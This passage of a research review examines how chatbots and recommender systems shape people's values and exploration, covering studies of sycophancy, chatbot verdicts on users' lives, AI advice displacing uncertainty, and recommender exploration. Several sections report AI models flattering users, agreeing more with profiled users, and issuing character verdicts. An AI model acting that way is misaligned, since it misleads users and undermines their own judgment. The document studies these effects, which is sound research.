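| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to ghost someone after three dates, and the chatbot says it was. |
| Moderate | A user wants to study art, but the user's parents want engineering. The chatbot says the parents are right. |
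| Severe | Over more than 30 messages, a user asks for verdicts on divorce, parenting, work, politics and money, and trusts the chatbot's judgment above their own. |

According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones in 1 in 210 and mild ones in 1 in 70. These rates include conversations about code and homework, where values seldom come up. The study also combined value judgments with two other risks, the other two being false beliefs, and actions that go against a person's values. At least one of the three reached a moderate or severe level in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

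In the moderate and severe cases involving value judgments, the chatbot most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely challenged them.

The grades are approximate. On a test set of 50 conversations, the model matched a human rater's grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time. But one grade is a large gap on this scale, since it separates a single question about ghosting from advice to give up art.

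Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret. They found no distorted value judgments in the main sample. In 0.018% of conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message that Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me".

Regret is an awkward measure of self-knowledge. Someone who regrets a message may have just found out what she cares about. The search could also miss the people who had learned least about themselves, because someone whose values had shifted without her noticing would express no regret.

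In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have adopted value judgments or taken actions that weren't their own. The result for value judgments is shaky because the researchers never found a genuine case to test their detector on.

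Training a chatbot to earn thumbs-up might therefore encourage it to give verdicts. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which predicts what answers people will prefer and helps developers train chatbots. Selecting answers by its scores did not much change how common verdicts and similar responses were.

The study's definition leaves out the behavior most like that of a preference-exploiting assistant. The study instructed its grader not to count cases where the chatbot mainly agreed with a value judgment the user had already made. If a user complains repeatedly about a colleague and the chatbot calls the complaints valid each time, the grade for value judgments is "none". The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots reinforce what people already think.

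### Agreement and memory

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether chatbots agree more readily with people they have a record of. They had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks and send an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

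An answer counted as sycophantic, or too agreeable, if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, with two weeks of a student's conversations, or with a short profile based on those conversations. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no background | With conversations | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
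| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Suppose the jazz listener snaps at her sister for skipping a family dinner to sing with her choir, then asks Gemini whether she was wrong to snap. If these figures apply, Gemini would find some fault with her in about seven answers in ten without background on her, but in only about one in four with her profile.

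The extra agreement doesn't seem to have come from understanding the students better. In the two models tested for this, the increase wasn't related to how accurately the model could describe a student's personality. Three of the models also became more agreeable after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the student. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profiles, may have mattered more than what the profiles contained.

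Political mirroring did depend on what a model could infer about the student. Two of the models explained possible government policies on topics such as abortion and taxes, and students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation came to their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer than when it could infer nothing.

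This supports a version of the second premise for values. The more a person reveals about her politics, the less likely she may be to hear an explanation that departs from them. However, the study measured the models' answers, not their effect on the students' beliefs. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Dana Calacci, one of the researchers, says the benefits and risks of long interactions with like-minded models are still unknown.

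Sharma and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2025) that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair real conflicts with others. If the listener doesn't call her sister, she misses a chance to learn why her sister cares so much about the choir, and perhaps whether she could care about it too.

### Saying "I don't know"

Uncertainty gives people a reason to explore. The diner with ten nights left in town tried the new restaurant because she might have rated it anywhere from 0 to 100. If a chatbot had told her that she would rate it exactly 50, and she had believed the chatbot, she would have spent all ten nights at the familiar restaurant, which she rated 70, even if she would actually have rated the new one 90.

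A chatbot that tells people what they value can give them less reason to find out for themselves. Someone who isn't sure whether she wants children may spend more time with her nieces or ask her friends what being a parent is like. If a chatbot tells her that she clearly doesn't want any, and she accepts this, she has less reason to do either.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI advice makes people less willing to leave a question unanswered. The 3,132 participants received six hard questions about details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

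In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

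In the first four experiments, participants saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it. In the last, it appeared automatically, and the results were similar. When no money was at stake, people with AI got about 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it. Participants in the second experiment also rated their confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people without it.

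In the second experiment, people who played for money without AI got 33% of the questions right, declined 21% and got 46% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 1 cent per question. People with AI got 17% right and 81% wrong, and lost about 6 cents per question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and a person who has found chatbots reliable may have good reason to trust one about a film she barely remembers. The experiments show how easily people replace "I don't know" with an available answer, but not that they were foolish to do so. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested advice that is usually right.

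They also see no reason why the effect should be limited to films. It could be even stronger for values, because nobody can look up whether the listener wants children, so a confident answer may be hard to disprove. But she has evidence about her own feelings that she doesn't have about a football uniform. She also has far more at stake than the 10 cents that made people request the AI's answers less often.

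Staying unsure isn't always better. If people construct some of their values by committing to them, someone who waits for an answer may never find one. Someone undecided about having children could also wait until she can no longer have them.

### A portrait drawn from a month of chat

An assistant might also help people notice what they value. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat casually with a bot called Day for about a month. Participants sent 159 messages on average, on topics from video games to burnout. They filled in a standard 57-question survey that measures 19 values, such as tradition and self-direction (independence of thought and action).

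In interviews afterward, the researchers showed each participant a map of the topics that person had discussed and the feelings they had expressed about them. Some people found connections they had missed. One said it was striking "to see myself from not inside of my head". Eighteen of the 20 agreed that their map was accurate.

The researchers also had a model answer questions as each participant would, including questions participants had written themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?" Participants rated the answers from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing how the model had produced them. For the questions participants had written, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 and those based on their survey scores averaged 4.62, compared with 2.27 for answers written for an imaginary person with opposite values.

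By the end, 13 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. But when the model filled in the values survey on participants' behalf, it systematically overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. When participants compared a chart of the model's answers with a chart of their own, 15 of the 20 preferred their own.

Some of the errors came from what people hadn't talked about. One participant noticed that the model gave low priority to subjects he had never mentioned. Another pointed out that someone who hears only about her job will form an impression based on her job. A chatbot that had discussed savings and piano trios with the jazz listener, but not religion, could likewise underestimate how much religion matters to that person, and a tendency to underestimate tradition would increase the error.

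The study shows that people can recognize themselves in such a portrait, but it doesn't show that they know themselves better after seeing it. Yun and colleagues note that a persuasive explanation may influence how accurate people think it is. The participants were mostly in their early twenties, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks.

A trial of AI-supported reflection would need a comparison group and a measure of how clearly people understand their values. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 randomized trials of sustained conversations with AI (Luettgau and colleagues; Kirk, Davidson and colleagues). Neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. But people can come to understand their values more clearly without feeling better, for instance if they realize they chose the wrong career.

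### When people and models learn from each other

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that when a model and its users learn from each other, the users' existing beliefs will become entrenched, including false ones. They expect this because people treat the model's answers as independent evidence, even though those answers partly repeat their own views.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes observations of her own, which contain random errors, and tells the AI what she currently believes. The AI combines these reports and sends the result back to everyone. It gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and each person gives its answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking a belief at face value, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as certain as it claims to be. The group locks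 in on a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Suppose 100 people consult an AI that gives each person's report a weight of 0.2, and each person gives the AI's answer the same weight. The AI adds up the 100 reports at a fifth of their strength, which gives it 20 times one person's confidence. Each person then adds a fifth of that to her own confidence, an increase of four times what she started with, although nobody has observed anything new. As this repeats, early errors grow faster than new observations can correct them. If both weights are 0.05, each round adds only a quarter of a person's confidence, and the group eventually finds the right answer.

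This version assumes that one answer is right for everyone, which isn't true of the decision whether to have children. For self-knowledge, a more useful case is one person with a personalized assistant, where the condition for lock-in becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1. If the assistant takes everything she says at face value (λ₁ = 1), she locks in only if she gives its view of her more weight than her own. Users in the severe cases did roughly this when they said they trusted Claude's judgment more than their own.

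Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a language model. The simulated people held views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an authority whose opinions were based on theirs. On every topic, their views converged near one end of the range. But the researchers had told them to consult the authority, told them how far to trust it, and given them no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

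The real-world data are harder to interpret. They come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. Messages on moral, political and religious topics became less varied among people using GPT-4 but more varied among those using GPT-3.5.

They then checked whether variety began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure, it did at all three replacements they could study, but other measures gave no clear result for one of the three. They also followed the heaviest users individually and found that variety fell after updates in all six analyses. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure was not.

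Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. A new version might attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. The messages also show only what people asked about, not what they believed. For example, someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may have lost interest or may have joined a church.

### The missing measurements

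None of these studies compared people who used an assistant for a personal decision with similar people who didn't, and then checked months later whether they still stood by their choices. Researchers could run such a trial with people considering a career change, randomly assigning them to an assistant that gives verdicts, one that agrees with them, one that asks what matters to them, or no assistant. Participants would say what they value in their work and how sure they are, both at the start and a year later.

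Asking people how clear they feel about their values wouldn't be enough. The film experiments show that advice can make people more confident but less accurate, and researchers have no correct answers to check people's stated values against. They would need less direct evidence, such as whether people correctly predicted how they would feel about the new job, and whether they gave the same reasons for their choice when nobody reminded them of the assistant's advice.

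The studies also didn't measure what assistants fail to bring up. Sharma and colleagues graded conversations that took place, and Jain and colleagues chose the dilemmas the models answered. The jazz listener's assistant never mentions children or religious music, but a grader who read all her conversations would find nothing wrong with them.

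## Designs that protect people's learning about themselves

The makers of an assistant built to play only piano jazz could instead have it explain unfamiliar options to a listener before asking her to decide, include some of those options in what it plays, wait until she has looked around for herself, or let her choose how much it explores. Researchers have tested versions of most of these designs with real users, but have only modeled the effect of waiting. The tests mostly measure views, topics and watch time, not what people learn about themselves.

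### Teaching before asking

Assistants often answer a vague request with questions, which helps only if the person knows the answers. A first-time buyer of hiking boots can state her size and budget, but she can't say how deep the lugs (the ridges on the sole) should be if she doesn't know what they do. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin describe a model of such users called CoPref. It sorts a product's features by what a person needs before she can form a preference about them:

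- For a search feature, such as price, she only needs someone to ask her.
- For an experience feature, such as how slowly a film builds tension, she needs examples.
- For a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, she needs an explanation.

People can differ in which features they can judge without trying them. A violinist can say whether she would enjoy a string quartet tonight, but the jazz listener would have to hear one first. If the jazz listener's assistant only asks her, she has to guess, and the fruit game suggests that she will underestimate how much she would enjoy it.

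To check the model, the researchers had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody stated all ten preferences without help, and 44% asked for both kinds of help at some point. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. But the researchers counted any stated preference as a success. They didn't check whether it lasted or led to a sweater the person liked, so some participants may have constructed an answer just because they were asked for one.

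The same paper introduces CoShop, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) that covers clothes, films and books, with 100 simulated users for each category. Each user has a target, the last item a real customer bought or rated highly, but starts with preferences about only a few of its features. An AI agent can talk with the user for up to five turns. It then searches the catalog more thoroughly and recommends five items, and the user picks one. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target. It can fail by leaving the target out of its recommendations, or by teaching the user so little that she doesn't recognize it.

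Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received a full list of the user's preferences, and 27.6% when the user was still forming them. The table shows how often each model succeeded with users who were still forming their preferences. The last column gives the share of their preferences that users had formed by the end of the conversation, averaged over the three catalogs.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Preferences formed |
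|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 23% |

GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when users could answer any question it asked, but 28% when they needed examples or explanations for some features. GPT-4.1 mini, an older, smaller model, did better overall, probably because it talked to users for longer. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already said. None of the five models volunteered explanations.

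Giving two of the models the user's rating history didn't make up for this. Both became less accurate in all three catalogs, though some of the drops were small. Telling users more about the options helped GPT-4.1 mini, whose average rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its item descriptions during the conversation with complete ones. Simulated users who had complete descriptions and had formed all their preferences also picked the target more often than the agents ranked it first, which is a reason to leave the final choice to a well-informed person.

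CoPref is short for "co-constructed preferences", but the benchmark is closer to a test of preference discovery because each user's target is fixed before the conversation starts. If a user came to want something else, the agent would fail. Users also never revise a preference once formed. The researchers used statistics on past purchases to sort features into the three kinds, which produced some odd results. For example, every simulated reader needed an explanation before having a preference about a book's author. The models in the table are no longer the newest, so current assistants may do better.

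Teaching also has drawbacks. CoShop limits agents to 20 questions and ten example items because real users give up on assistants that ask too much. An agent that picks the examples can also influence what the user ends up wanting, and a test with a fixed target can't detect that influence.

### Adding unfamiliar items

In Chan and colleagues' proof that added exploration helps a learner, the assistant tries every option. A platform with millions of videos can't do that, so it has to choose which unfamiliar ones to show.

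In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared two approaches in live tests on a platform with billions of users. One rewarded the recommender for spreading its choices more evenly, which in effect added randomness. Recommendations became more varied and more obscure, but the platform's measure of enjoyment did not improve significantly, and strengthening the reward made the results slightly worse.

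The other approach multiplied the recommender's reward by four when a user enjoyed something from a new topic. Suppose a familiar piano trio earns 6 points and a string quartet, which is new to the listener, earns 4. The quartet then counts as 16, which encourages the system to recommend more like it. A quartet that the listener ignores still earns nothing. Over six weeks, this approach significantly improved the enjoyment measure. Users also engaged with more topics than the comparison group, and the gap widened over time. In Knight's simulations, moderate random error helped, but on this platform only surprises that users liked seem to have helped.

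The multiplier doesn't reward everything that would teach the listener about her tastes. The system gets no reward for playing a quartet she dislikes, even though she could learn a lot from it. The test also defined "new" loosely, as any topic the user hadn't engaged with in the past seven days. In Chen and colleagues' data, 19% of recorded choices met this definition, and 12% met a stricter one that looked back a year. More than a third of the apparent discoveries were returns to something the user had engaged with in the past year.

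Later systems use language models to choose the new topics. A recommender trained on past viewing can suggest quartets to jazz fans only if some jazz fans have already moved on to quartets, which is unlikely if nobody suggested any. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that older exploration systems still have this feedback loop. A language model can connect jazz to quartets from general knowledge. In live tests, that paper's system and the one in *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) both produced more novel and better recommendations than the systems they were compared with.

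The largest recent test with detailed results comes from Google. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the titles of videos a person had watched, describe that person's interests and suggest three new interests related to each. For every request, the system picked one existing interest and one new one at random and searched for matching videos. A separate ranking system then selected the videos the person saw.

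After more than 30 days, users of the new system had engaged with 0.04% more topics and watched for 0.04% longer than a comparison group that kept the platform's existing recommender. If people engage with ten topics each, that is one extra topic for every 250 people. The difference measures only what the new system added to the existing recommender, not the effect of exploration as a whole, but it is still a very small change in what people try.

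The ranking system may have been part of the reason. Videos chosen for a new interest appeared 41% less often than videos chosen for an existing one, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking system does poorly at surfacing novel videos. It may instead have shown only the most promising ones, in which case people would watch a smaller share of novel videos if it showed more.

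A test of *NEXT* (2026) on a short-video platform with about 100 million users had larger effects. It uses an AI model to analyze videos and find ones that follow logically from what a person has watched. The system increased watch time by 0.53% and the number of different videos people saw by 0.51%. Since the two figures are almost the same, people may have seen more videos only because they watched for longer.

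### How one unrequested video changed a feed

Exploration can also have unintended effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave these videos a small boost in the rankings for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

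During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% *higher* in the boosted group than in the other group, though only 18% of the boosted group and 2% of the other group received a reminder. If the reminders caused the whole difference, they nearly doubled late-night use among the people who received one because of the boost. Eight weeks after the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

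Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it received little data that could correct the estimate. The reminders provided that data, and the recommender then showed these users more videos of related kinds.

The changes in people's feeds only partly fit this explanation. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by 1.5% during the campaign, from about 2.03% to 2.06%, while the share for games rose by 3.9%. Some of the shift may come from the extra late-night viewing itself, if people watch different things then. An effect this large from a single video also needs replication.

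If the explanation is right, the system discovered tastes that people already had, but the study doesn't show that the people discovered them too. The study also shows how a recommender can satisfy people's tastes while working against their values. Someone may enjoy celebrity videos at 3 a.m. and still wish, on reflection, that she had gone to bed. The recommender would learn from her viewing that she enjoyed the videos, but not that she wished she had stopped watching and slept.

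### Waiting before helping

Suppose the listener has two weeks to find something new to do with her evenings. Her assistant could guide her in the first week and leave her to look around in the second, or it could do the reverse. Battu (2026), in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, compares such schedules in a mathematical model of problem solving:

dB/dt = ρ(1 − A)(1 − B)

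dC/dt = αA(1 − B) − δC

B is the share of possible ideas she has come up with herself, and C is how firmly she is fixed on the assistant's suggestion. A is 1 when the assistant guides her fully and 0 when she is on her own. The other symbols are rates: ρ is how fast she finds ideas by herself, α is how strongly help narrows her focus, and δ is how fast that narrowing wears off. In the first equation, she adds ideas of her own only to the extent that the assistant isn't guiding her. In the second, help narrows her focus most when she has few ideas to compare with the assistant's suggestion.

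Suppose she starts with no ideas, α is 1, ρ is 2 per week and δ is 0.5 per week. After two weeks, she has come up with 86% of the possible ideas on either schedule, but C is 0.48 if the help came first and 0.11 if it came second. In the model, the variance of the ideas she goes on to consider is proportional to 1/(λ + C), where λ is how focused she would be without help. If λ is 1, the variance is 68% of what it would be without help when the help came first, and 90% when it came second.

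The result reverses if her own ideas come slowly and the narrowing wears off fast. With ρ at 0.5 and δ at 2, C is 0.06 when the help comes first and 0.26 when it comes second. She has few ideas of her own by the time the late help arrives, and its effect doesn't have a week to fade. In general, late help narrows her less only if ρ is greater than δ.

Battu has not tested the model on people but proposes an experiment in which participants would work out how a small system of causes and effects behaves. Some would get help at the start, some would get the same help after working alone for a while, and some would get none. All of them would then work on related problems without help, and the researchers would measure how varied their approaches were. An experiment on tastes could have people sample unfamiliar music alone, either before or after a week of an assistant's picks, and then predict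 how much they would enjoy other pieces.

A companion model, from Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, is more about the kind and amount of help than its timing. It treats the ability to explore as something that grows with use and declines without it:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z, where s = s₀ − αa

Here z is the ability to explore, s is how much a person explores, s₀ is how much she would explore without AI, and a is how much AI help she gets. α is positive if the help replaces exploration and negative if it encourages exploration, for example by offering competing ideas for her to judge. η is how fast practice builds the ability, and ρ now stands for how fast the ability declines.

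With Battu's illustrative values, a person's ability, if it starts high, settles at about 0.95 without AI and 0.71 when *a* is 0.5. If *a* stays above 0.58, her ability declines toward zero. Once it has fallen below about 0.05, it keeps declining even if she stops using AI.

The two models differ on whether the harm lasts. In the timing model, the narrowing always fades after the help ends. In the other model, it can become permanent, but only by assuming that γ is greater than 1, which makes a nearly lost ability very hard to rebuild. That may be true of a company that has lost all its experienced engineers. It is less plausible for tastes, since someone who hasn't tried new music in years can still go to a concert. Neither model uses data on real people.

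Waiting may also do little for a timid listener, who could spend her week alone playing piano trios.

### Letting people decide how much to explore

*Exploration on Demand* (2025) proposes that platforms give users a switch for exploration. To find out when people would want it on, the researchers had a language model compare lists of recommendations on users' behalf. Given a history of 50 items, the model chose five-item lists that included exploration 73% of the time. Given a history of ten items, it chose the lists without exploration 52% of the time when they had five items and 62% of the time when they had ten. The researchers suggest that a system needs to know someone fairly well before it can choose good experiments for them. But a language model's choices can't show what a person would have discovered, and the researchers acknowledge that its judgments are not definitive human validation.

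Other systems automatically decide how much variety to offer. The one in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) estimates whether a user wants something new or familiar and adjusts its recommendations to match. This is convenient, but a person who always seems to want the familiar will be shown the least variety, even though she may have the most left to discover.

People may not use the controls they already have. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Douyin who had all noticed their feeds becoming repetitive. In response, eight kept scrolling, six switched to another app, four tried to search, and only three marked items as "not interested". One of those three said that the app just replaced the items with more of the same category. Nine participants wanted something different but couldn't say what,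 and one said they couldn't search for a hobby they hadn't heard of.

Xie and Qi, of Xiaohongshu, designed an assistant called RED-REC for this situation. After a person has scrolled for a while, it describes her feed to her, for instance as 75% food and fashion, and mentions other topics she has paused on. It then offers a few options to click, such as more travel or a complete surprise. Once she chooses a direction, it replaces 20% to 30% of the items in her feed at each refresh.

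In a test of RED-REC, 28 people each spent 15 minutes exploring a feed in which two topics made up about 80% of the content. Half had RED-REC, and the other half had a chat window that used the same AI model but waited for them to write something. People with RED-REC looked at 7.4 topics on average, and those with the chat window looked at 4.1. Only seven of the 14 people with the chat window opened it in the first five minutes. Four of the other seven said later that they hadn't known what to say.

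Unlike the chat window, RED-REC started the conversation, described the feed and offered options, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference. The number of topics also rose partly because RED-REC showed people new ones. People spent longer on the new items than on the original ones, 4.8 seconds on average compared with 2.3, which suggests some interest. But everyone used the assistant only once, and its novelty may have made them more curious than they would be after a month.

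Several participants said that RED-REC had shown them something about themselves, and one compared it to a mirror. But the researchers had assembled and assigned the feeds, so a feed that was 75% food and fashion was not evidence about the person looking at it. People may recognize themselves in a description that doesn't come from their own choices, which is a reason for caution about any assistant that describes its users to themselves. The topics participants had paused on were better evidence, since those pauses were their own behavior. One participant hadn't noticed pausing on outdoor posts and was surprised to find hiking and camping appealing.

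Another kind of control is a profile that people can read and correct. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, more than 80% of users said that an AI-written label described a group of their recently watched videos very or extremely closely. Users' complaints included outdated interests and interests that the system had inferred from a few stray views. Users could easily fix these mistakes if they could edit the profile, which the researchers list as future work. But while the jazz listener could then delete an interest she has outgrown, she couldn't add string quartets if she doesn't know she would like them.

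### What developers' rules ask for

AI companies have also published rules for how their assistants should treat users. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives and not to optimize for engagement or reliance, though it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. An update in October 2025 added that the models should support people's ties to the wider world and not encourage emotional reliance on the assistant.

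These rules address flattery and dependence more directly than missed discoveries. An assistant could follow all of them and still play only piano jazz. The listener might well endorse this on reflection, because she doesn't know what else she would like. A better test would be whether she would endorse it after hearing a few quartets, but someone would have to play them to her first.

### What exploration costs a company

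A company that shows someone an unfamiliar video gives up the chance to show a safer one. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), who work at Google, report that ordinary tests of this kind of exploration often find neutral or even negative effects on engagement, though they believe such tests miss its long-term benefits. Tests can miss benefits that both groups share. If people shown a new video respond well to it, the recommender can suggest it to everyone, including the comparison group.

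*PIE* (2023) describes a way to separate these effects. In one comparison, users saw exploratory videos but the recommender learned nothing from their reactions. This isolates the downside of showing people less certain choices. Even then, a measure of users' connections with creators rose by 0.55%.

The downside of exploring depends on how a platform does it. In the Netflix model by Zielnicki and colleagues, purely random recommendations had the largest downside. In a later Netflix experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better recommendations increased engagement and moved viewing away from the biggest hits, though individual viewers may still have tried nothing unfamiliar.

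Computing costs also affect design choices. Wang and colleagues tested a small and a larger language model for suggesting new interests. The larger one did better on creativity, but they used the small one in the live test because it was faster and cheaper to run.

A company can also lose interest in exploration before the user does, much as Chan and colleagues' simulated assistants stopped exploring. Once the company knows enough to keep her watching, it has more to lose than gain from further experiments.

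### Who decides that a person should explore more

The listener asked for music she enjoys, not for self-knowledge. A designer who makes her explore puts his own goal ahead of hers, and she spends evenings listening to music she likes less. She may not know that the system is experimenting on her, in which case she can't refuse. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, notes that recommenders have mixed exploratory items in with the rest because these items often don't match users' interests.

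One reply is that every recommender already decides how much exploration a user gets. A system built to maximize watch time sets it at whatever amount keeps people watching. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks exploitation is neutral, but it doesn't show that more exploration would be better for the user.

A stronger reply is that many people, including most of those Xie and Qi interviewed, want to explore but don't know how. After the main experiment, 11 of the 14 people with the chat window said yes when asked whether they would have preferred the AI to speak first, though Xie and Qi write elsewhere in the paper that five expressed this preference. For people who want to explore, an assistant that suggests something new is doing what they want. The reply doesn't apply to a listener who is happy with her piano trios.

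For her, it matters whether the assistant offers exploration or imposes it. It could label one track in twenty as outside her usual taste and let her skip it or turn the feature off. She would lose very little, and she would know why the track was there. Labels might lead people to skip more of the unfamiliar tracks, so they could learn less than they would from hidden exploration. Getting their consent seems worth that loss, especially since the sleep campaign shows that a platform's good intentions don't guarantee a good result.

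The objection is stronger when values are at stake. Someone has to decide which ways of life an assistant should bring up, and an assistant that keeps mentioning parenthood could pressure people who have decided against it. The listener's assistant could avoid most of this by raising the subject only when a decision depends on it. If she asks for a savings plan, it can ask once whether she wants to allow for children, just as it would ask when she hopes to retire. If she says no, it can leave children out of the plan and not ask again. If she says she doesn't know, it can show her the plan with and without children and leave the question open.
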